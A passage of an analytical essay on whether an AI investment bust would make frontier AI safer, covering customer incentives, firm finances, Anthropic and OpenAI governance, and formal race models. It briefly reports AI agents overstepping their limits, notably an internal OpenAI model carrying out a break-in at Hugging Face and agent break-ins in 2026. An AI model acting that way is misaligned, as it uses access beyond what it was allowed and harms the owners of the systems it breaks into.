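The buyer chooses the cheaper agent, even though the other agent would be better for society as a whole. Laws that let people harmed by the agent sue the buyer would correct this, as long as those people could prove the agent caused the harm and the buyer could afford to pay.

Some customers cause harm on purpose, and a fraudster wants a reliable model as much as a bank does. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Much of that revenue may have come from commercial violations that endangered nobody, but a firm short of money would have a reason to look less hard for violations of any kind.

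Even a conscientious buyer cannot test for rare disasters. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a company that tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. It would need about three million trials for a 95% chance. Yet if businesses gave the agent a billion tasks, it would fail about a thousand times. The developer sees far more of this use than any single buyer, so buyers have to trust the developer to look for such failures and report them.

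### Paying for autonomy

Businesses also pay for agents that do more by themselves. Menlo Ventures found that agents now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Anthropic earns 79% of its revenue from usage charges, so an agent that works for six hours brings in more than one that stops after ten minutes to ask a question. Advertising gives social networks a similar incentive to keep people scrolling, although AI firms bill their customers for the extra use.

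Large, unexpected bills give business customers a reason to keep AI agents under control. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A company that has had such a scare will want spending limits and someone to watch its agents.

Most businesses still seem to supervise their AI agents. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that companies' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, much like other business spending. If agents were working around the clock without human direction, use would be spread evenly across the week. This is consistent with agents taking hundreds of steps on a task, since an employee can start the task on Tuesday morning and check it before lunch. But supervision costs wages, so companies will be tempted to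 drop it as agents become more reliable, and a company trying to survive a bust would be tempted sooner.

### Whether tools built for customers protect everyone else

Someone who thinks business customers do improve safety could reply that much of what these customers buy has wider benefits. Companies have long watched for employees who steal data or exceed their authority, and they now want similar monitoring for AI agents. A developer that learns to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions at a bank can use the same methods to stop it from breaking into someone else's computers. Business revenue also pays the engineers who build these tools, while a firm that sold only advertising would have less commercial reason to hire them.

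This argument works well for failures that hurt both buyers and the public, such as agents that ignore instructions or leak passwords. It is weaker for a model that behaves well in everyday work but would help a skilled user make a biological weapon. A bank gains almost nothing from a filter against that, and may find it a nuisance if it blocks harmless requests.

Customers also have no influence over models they never use. Developers run their newest models internally for months, often with fewer restrictions, to do research and help build the next ones. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and no customer had tested it or could stop paying for it.

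## Which firms would survive, and who controls them

A bust would put pressure on every AI firm and change which firms are left. If developers that depend on investors closed while advertising companies carried on, more people would get their AI from advertising companies, even if no survivor changed its products or rules.

Suppose, with invented figures, that advertising companies provide 50% of all AI use, independent developers with large reserves provide 30%, and independents that still need outside money provide 20%. If the last group closes, then:

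new share of advertising companies = old share + share of the closed firms × fraction of their users who move to advertising companies

If those users divide among the surviving firms in proportion to the firms' size, 62.5% of them go to advertising companies, and those companies' share of all use rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 90% of them go to advertising companies, the share rises to 68%. The higher figure is more realistic if most of the users pay nothing, as at ChatGPT, because a developer that charges by use gains little from serving them.

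### How the firms compare

| | Google and Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main income | Advertising | Usage charges, mostly to businesses | Subscriptions and business sales |
| Recent results | Google made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 | Positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 |
| Money to fall back on | Profits from older businesses | About $264 billion, including credit | More than $100 billion |
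| Main commitments | Data centres, which they pay for largely from profits | About $900 billion, mostly for computing | $600 billion for data-centre capacity |
| Need for outside money | Low | Low until about 2028 | High |

Even the advertising companies sometimes want investors' money. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* links to a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. If investors refused, Meta could build less and still own a very profitable business, whereas OpenAI has no older business to support it.

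Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that suppliers had already promised some of the money Anthropic raised in November. Google's $10 billion share purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted against earlier financing agreements, so Anthropic can draw $12.5 billion less under those agreements later. This was still a good exchange for a firm worried about a bust, because the earlier promises came with conditions. AMD's, for example, depended on its chips meeting delivery and deployment milestones. Amazon's convertible notes also became shares, so Anthropic no longer has to repay them.

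That leaves the computing contracts as Anthropic's main fixed obligation. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions. That could become true once its payments rise after September 2027.

A bust might also make computing cheaper. Remmelt (2025) argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, replied that a slowdown would mostly hurt the owners of data centres and leave cheap computing for AI companies, because developers can cut training and research quickly, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. That argument is weaker now than it was in April 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have long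 contracts for computing. If market prices halved, they would still owe what those contracts specify unless their suppliers agreed to renegotiate, while a new competitor could rent at the lower price.

### Whether users would see more ads

An advertising company's chatbot may not carry ads. ChatGPT has them, while as of January 2026 Google had no plans to put ads in Gemini. If OpenAI closed and its users moved to Gemini, they might at first see fewer ads in their chatbot. But Google and Meta already use their AI products to sell ads in other ways. If their rivals closed, advertising companies would first gain more of the world's AI use and more of the data from it. More ads could follow, especially once users had fewer ad-free chatbots to switch to.

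The shift toward advertising would also depend on who bought the failed developers. Knight Lee, another commenter on Remmelt's post, expected stronger companies to buy failing AI firms and suggested that Microsoft might absorb OpenAI. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud computing, so that sale would encourage advertising less than a sale to Google or Meta would. Competition law might stop Google from buying a large rival, but Google's 2024 deal for Character.AI's founders and technology suggests it could get much of the benefit without a takeover.

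A bust would change the mix of surviving firms most if several independents failed together. Knight Lee doubted that they would, since one firm's failure shifts expected profits to other firms, but put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Remmelt thought failures would spread because the whole industry depends on investors believing in future returns, and the collapse of a leading firm would shake that belief.

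### The case for rich parents

A laboratory inside a profitable company does not have to raise money from investors every year or two to survive, so it can hold back a product that isn't ready. Knight Lee pointed to Bell Labs, Google's research and Jeff Bezos's space company, whose owners were willing to fund years of work without much profit. Google's wait before putting ads in Gemini is a small example from AI. If only laboratories like these survived a bust, the industry could become more patient.

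Remmelt objected that nobody has ever spent more than $600 billion a year on research without expecting much profit. Parent companies also have shareholders to satisfy.

Rich owners have also been careless. xAI was already well funded at the time of Grok's image scandal, and its owner, SpaceX, raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Google and Meta can afford to wait for income from AI, but they'll want AI to help the advertising business that pays for it. Facebook was already rich when it set goals for how much time teenagers spent on its products.

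### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Ownership rules might let an independent firm resist revenue pressure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026). This requirement gives directors legal room to sacrifice profit for safety, but does not specify how much. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

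Votes and claims on profit belong to different classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four of the seven directors | No |
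| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders can elect the other three directors without anyone else's support because they hold 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new shares cannot dilute this percentage. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A voters. The founders lose the 50.1% after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining.

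The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones. At the time of the filing, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees must also tell the company about new trustees in advance, through a board committee that includes its president, Daniela Amodei. This gives management a chance to influence who oversees it, though not a veto.

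The trust's power over Anthropic is mostly indirect, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can choose directors who would refuse a dangerous launch, but the trustees cannot normally refuse it themselves.

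Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create most of the danger. A firm losing ground to less careful rivals would be tempted to use this argument.

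### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

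On paper, the committee has more direct power over launches than Anthropic's trust does. Its independence is less certain because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Ordinarily, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

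### What happens when they need money

If a bust cut Anthropic's value to $300 billion and it had to sell $50 billion of new shares, the buyers would own about 14% of the company. The founders' ordinary shares, now roughly 10% of the total, would fall to about 8.5%. But the new investors could not outvote the founders, who would still cast 50.1% of the general vote, or the trust, which would still elect four directors.

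Investors could refuse to buy shares, though. In a bust, an investor with cash can ask for a lower price, a board seat or a change to the charter before investing. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors accept weak voting rights when they are eager to own a company, but they would have less reason to do so if the company were running out of cash.

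Lenders and suppliers can put pressure on a firm without having votes. A loan contract might require the firm to keep a minimum amount of cash, which would make it harder to delay a release for long. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it financing to help pay its rent and has bought about $1 billion of its shares. The shares carry no vote, but Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic's products.

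Pressure could also come from inside the company. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust arrangement. After the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That limits outside investors' influence, but the founders have their own motive to protect the share price, since each one's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens that motive without removing it, and many employees would presumably lose savings if the share price collapsed.

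OpenAI's funders have already obtained a change in its structure. Remmelt noted in April 2025 that its $40 billion funding round was based on the company becoming for-profit by the end of the year, and it restructured that October. Capital was plentiful then, so a shortage would probably give investors more influence. But the change also needed the cooperation of state attorneys general, and California used its agreement to protect the foundation's control and the safety committee's power. A critic quoted by Fortune expected OpenAI to ask for changes to that agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. A regulator who can block changes and owns no shares may be a better safeguard here than another class of stock.

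Facebook also shows the limits of voting control, since Zuckerberg had most of the votes when he filled the mobile News Feed with ads. Founder control lets founders do what they want, including making money quickly. Anthropic's trust is meant to guard against that, but few outsiders could sue to enforce its terms. Sharma found that an investor or group would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's current value, that probably means tens of billions of dollars in shares. Amazon and Google, which held about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company at the listing, presumably could not qualify because their shares carry no votes.

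### Whether anyone has used these powers

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is the best-known attempt to overrule an AI company's management. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the board was not blocking a product. But the board had the legal power to remove him and could not make the decision last, even though OpenAI was in no financial trouble.

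Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a launch that management wanted. Either may have influenced decisions privately, and executives may avoid proposals they expect a board to reject. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its pauses in November 2026 put safety ahead of sales, but its chief executive supported them. The trust has not yet publicly had to decide whether to oppose a launch that the chief executive wanted when the company needed the money.

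## Whether a bust would ease the race between frontier developers

A board could hold back a dangerous model more easily if the company's rivals were slowing down too, and the optimistic argument depends on a bust slowing them. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of technology races, which help to separate the ways a bust would reduce the danger from the ways it would increase it.

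### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

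A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − h if a rival's AI succeeds, where h is the team's hostility. A team with h = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with h = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

leader's safety level = lead over the runner-up ÷ h (up to a maximum of 1)

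Suppose the lead is 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an average payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win would also give it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.5. It would then overtake, because its average payoff would be about 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing.

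Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
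| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Three | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. In these calculations, fewer teams and less hostility usually make the race safer, which supports the optimistic argument. But having fewer teams can increase the risk when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and hostility is 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1% to 4.7%. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams.

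The table also assumes that the remaining teams are a random selection, but a bust would probably close the weakest developers first. If every team knows the others' capabilities, losing the weakest doesn't change the leader's advantage over the runner-up, so the risk stays the same. In this model, the failure of a dozen small AI companies would affect the risk much less than the failure of OpenAI, which is close to the front and needs outside money.

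### Luck, impatience and falling behind

The team with the highest score always wins in the original model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A country with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little, so races are usually safer. Knowing a rival's capability is also less dangerous when m is low. Countries that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and unless m is high, this outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

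Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If a bust stopped developers from training bigger versions of their current models and led them to look for new methods, luck would probably matter more, which would support the optimists' view.

In one version of this model, the loser can also cause a disaster. If neither country knows its capability, hostility is 0.9 and both countries' precautions count equally, each chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Precautions slow only the country that takes them, but both countries share the benefit. AI developers are in a similar position, since a company in third place can still release a dangerous agent.

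*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would slow down without government orders. Each firm keeps choosing how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

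A bust would make firms less patient, because investors would demand a higher return. Impatience favours racing if the danger grows as technology gets further ahead of safety research. A bust would also reduce the profit from each advance, which favours slowing down. One of their examples starts in the middle range, where the firms might race or slow down. If the discount rate slightly more than doubled, racing would be the only lasting outcome from a level start. If the growth in profit from a firm's own progress instead fell by a fifth, all-out racing would become unstable. With both changes together, either outcome is possible again.

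Even if a bust left only one developer, that developer might not stop early. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. They find that two rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But the monopolist also keeps going until the risk to its profits outweighs the gain, ignoring the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

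*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about races in which the winner takes nearly everything. In such races, it can be rational for firms to deploy a dangerous system even when they expect to lose money on it, and a greater risk of catastrophe makes this more common. The paper suggests legal liability as a remedy, but after a bust, firms might have too little money left to pay for the damage.

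There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a race lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

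The two main hypotheses failed. Players did not take significantly fewer unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, players were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead took fewer unsafe steps if both had just played safely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). The title overstates the evidence about falling behind. The evidence that players copied their opponent's risks was much stronger, and it suggests that one desperate company could make its rivals less careful.

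### What a bust would change in the model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility depends on how much better it is to win than to let a rival win:

h = 1 − (value of a rival's success ÷ value of one's own success)

Suppose the runner-up values its own success at 100 and a rival's success at 60, because it would also benefit from a world with safe, powerful AI. Its hostility is 0.4. If a bust reduces the profit from winning, so that the runner-up values its own success at only 80, its hostility falls to 0.25.

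The owners of a company close to bankruptcy, however, may lose everything they have invested if a rival wins, so they might value a rival's success at only 40. Their hostility is then 0.5, even though the prize is smaller. The original model gives every team the same hostility, but the runner-up's is the relevant one here because the leader's choice depends on whether the runner-up would overtake.

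| Case | Runner-up's own success | Rival's success | Hostility | Leader's advantage | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the bust | 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Smaller prize | 80 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Smaller prize, runner-up near bankruptcy | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Smaller prize, cheap computing halves the lead | 80 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
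| All three changes | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A smaller prize makes the race much safer, but either a desperate runner-up or a smaller lead can more than cancel the benefit. In the last three rows, the leader takes greater risks even if its own finances are sound. If Anthropic were ahead and OpenAI were close to failure, Anthropic would still be under pressure to take risks despite its cash.

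*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between great powers, finds that a less capable laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A developer that runs out of money years behind the frontier is therefore a smaller worry, at least in the race to be first, though it could still sell a badly tested product.

Smaller training runs would give safety researchers more time, but more developers could afford to do them. A bust confined to the United States might also narrow the gap with China. A commenter on Remmelt's post about an AI crash pointed out that China's leading AI developers are either its biggest technology companies or firms those companies support. If American developers that depend on investors had to cut back while Chinese ones carried on, the leading developer would have less time to spend on safety without losing its lead.

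### How soon spending cuts would reach research

A fall in share prices does not immediately slow research. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in computing power, so a spending cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then further advances might have brought investors back. He accepts that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a great deal. One reader had expected a bust to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, but found Todd's point about past investment persuasive.

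Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, also thinks core research would survive a bust. The leading developers would lose some computing power and staff, but he says that firms have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction and that many researchers care more about the work than the pay.

Planned data centres are less certain than finished ones. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 American data centres were planned or under construction in March 2026. Ramzanali expects the big cloud companies to stop some of this building in a bust, lay off staff, cut research and look for new sources of revenue. If he is right, both arguments about a bust would be partly true of the same companies.

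A drop in sales could even speed up research for a while, because OpenAI and Anthropic have long computing contracts. They could use the idle chips for training at little extra cost, having already agreed to pay for them, until their money ran out. If suppliers refused to deliver more chips, however, research would slow.

Better methods also let developers do more with the same chips:

effective computing power = physical computing power × efficiency of methods

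Suppose physical computing power and the efficiency of AI methods both normally triple every year, so that effective computing power grows ninefold a year. If a bust stops growth in physical computing for two years but methods improve as before, effective power grows ninefold over the two years instead of 81-fold, and the field ends up one year behind. If a shortage of researchers and experiments also cuts the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, the field ends up about 1.6 years behind. These delays begin only once the data centres already under construction are finished.

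Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the race model, discusses a bust in *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*. A commenter on the post estimated that a bust might reduce the computing power available for training by 2031 to a third of an optimistic projection. At the growth rates above, that would delay developers by only about six months. The commenter thought annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would be enough for one company to keep training much larger models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already in that range, at an annual rate of $68 billion, though a bust could reduce its sales.

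Survivors could also buy the failed companies' assets, including nearly finished data-centre sites, and hire their researchers. Remmelt expects the leftover computing power to stay cheap for at least the three years that the chips last. He worries that some researchers, without managers pressing them for products, might use it to invent kinds of model that need less data and computing. Such a discovery could let many more developers reach the frontier, although researchers without launch deadlines might also spend more time on safety.

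Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that companies abandon. This could give safety researchers computing power they cannot otherwise afford. It would also keep some of the cheapest chips away from struggling developers, if the government acquired them first.

### The 2022 downturn and the AI winters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, during a technology downturn and three weeks after Meta announced its first round of mass layoffs. An intense race among AI companies began even though money was scarce, and the scarcity may have made companies more eager to join. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, the journalist Brian Merchant said ChatGPT gave the industry a working demonstration after years of disappointing ideas such as NFTs (digital collectibles). Investors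 who did not believe in it still feared missing out.

Restraint also became harder for other developers. Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude, but put it on sale a few months after ChatGPT's launch. But the 2022 downturn came mainly from higher interest rates, and investors had not lost faith in AI. OpenAI also had Microsoft's support. The episode is good evidence that a race can begin when money is generally short, but weak evidence about whether a bust that starts in AI would ease one.

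The AI winters are closer in that respect, because funders had lost confidence in the technology. The first began in the mid-1970s, when the British and American governments cut their support after years of unmet promises. The second followed in the late 1980s, as companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were costly to maintain and often unreliable. Many firms went out of business that had sold these systems or the special computers that ran them.

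Progress slowed in both periods, but research did not stop. In the second winter, researchers developed early versions of methods now central to AI, including networks for recognising images and for handling long sequences. These took decades to become powerful, partly because computers were too slow. After a bust now, researchers would have enormous data centres to try new ideas in, so a discovery could matter much sooner. We can also learn little from the winters about whether less money makes developers more careful, since the systems of the time could not have caused a catastrophe.

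### Whether a crash would open or close the chance to regulate

Even a bust that barely slowed research could make AI safer if governments used the time to pass better laws. Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, reports that Asad Ramzanali sees a crash as a significant opportunity for reform. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and worked in the White House science office under President Biden.

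He wants Congress to prepare its reforms before a crash, a lesson he draws from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Lawmakers wrote that long law quickly, with little time for debate. Some studies found that it made finance safer, but the largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. In 2023 the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank, although the bank was not on the list of institutions considered important to the whole financial system.

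Ramzanali's plans include creating a regulator for AI and digital markets, separating companies that develop AI from those that own data centres, and banning advertising based on surveillance. The ban would close off one of the easiest sources of income for a chatbot company in trouble. It would also be hard to pass during a bust, because companies could say they needed the revenue to survive.

Remmelt also thinks a crash would make it easier to restrict AI companies, because their executives would be distracted and short of money, and the press and public would be angrier at them. But he thinks people who work on AI safety are badly placed to take advantage of this. Many of them advise AI companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon become very powerful, which the public would find hard to believe after a crash. He also considers them too isolated from other groups with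 complaints about AI, and unused to civil disobedience. He proposes funding a separate movement led by experienced organisers.

Leicht fears that the chance would be lost. Many experts on advanced AI earned their reputation by predicting faster progress than others expected, and a crash would make them look wrong even if the technology kept improving. He thinks laws against catastrophic risks would suffer because they depend on politicians believing in rapid progress. He advises anyone closely associated with such predictions to keep quiet for a while. But if policymakers stopped judging AI by its latest products, he thinks they might pay more attention to what developers do with their internal models.

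Armstrong also expects funders, journals and young researchers to lose interest in AI safety, and he suggests working more closely with people who study the present harms of AI, such as chatbots that manipulate users. He expected a bust to leave more time because he assumed that by then large language models would have proved not to lead to human-level AI. Progress since he wrote has made that much less likely. A bust today could easily come from weak profits while the technology kept improving. That would leave less extra time, and critics would still have a reason to dismiss the danger.

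These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different laws in mind. A crash would help people who want to regulate debt, protect workers or restrict the use of personal data, since the damage would be visible and voters would be angry. But a law to prevent AI from escaping human control would be harder to pass if the public had decided that AI was mostly hype. Remmelt and Leicht both expect talk of powerful AI to lose credibility. Remmelt welcomes a broad backlash against the industry, while Leicht fears it would produce badly designed rules.

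The case for safety laws depends less on predictions now than it did when they wrote. Its supporters can point to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. A crash in AI shares should weaken that evidence less than it would weaken a forecast, because the break-ins have already happened. However, politicians dealing with a recession might give it little attention.

### A bust compared with a planned slowdown

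Developers and governments could also slow the race on purpose. In July 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do so. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, have outsiders test them and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Critics of such plans warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

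A planned slowdown could target the most dangerous work and leave the money for safety research in place. A bust would stop whatever a company could no longer afford, which might include the safety research. It could also cut safety budgets outside the companies, because some of the field's donors hold much of their wealth in AI shares. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, models that are already ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause, for as long as it takes safety research to catch up:

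waiting time = distance ahead of safety research ÷ speed of safety research

Suppose models are ahead of safety research by half a year of full-speed development, and safety research moves at half that speed. It would catch up during a one-year pause in development. If a bust halved the speed of safety research, catching up would take two years. Investors might return sooner, and companies could then start racing again before safety research had caught up.

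A slowdown by one company achieves little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect Anthropic's training delay to gain two to three days, only 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A bust that hit several leading developers, and cut their smaller experiments as well as their largest training runs, could gain more time for each week of delay. But if a company only postponed its largest training run to save cash, the delay might gain as little time as Anthropic's.

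A joint slowdown depends on whether each firm can tell what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that agreements are harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Evaluators inside the companies would shorten the time that models stay hidden. A bust would not make internal work more visible, so a company that cut back could not be sure its rivals had done the same.

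Falling profits might still make firms more willing to sign an agreement, since they would have less to give up by slowing down, but the agreement would be harder to keep. In the model, the main penalty for cheating is a return to all-out racing, which reduces the cheating firm's future profits. A company with a year of cash left and no one willing to lend it more may have few future profits to lose.
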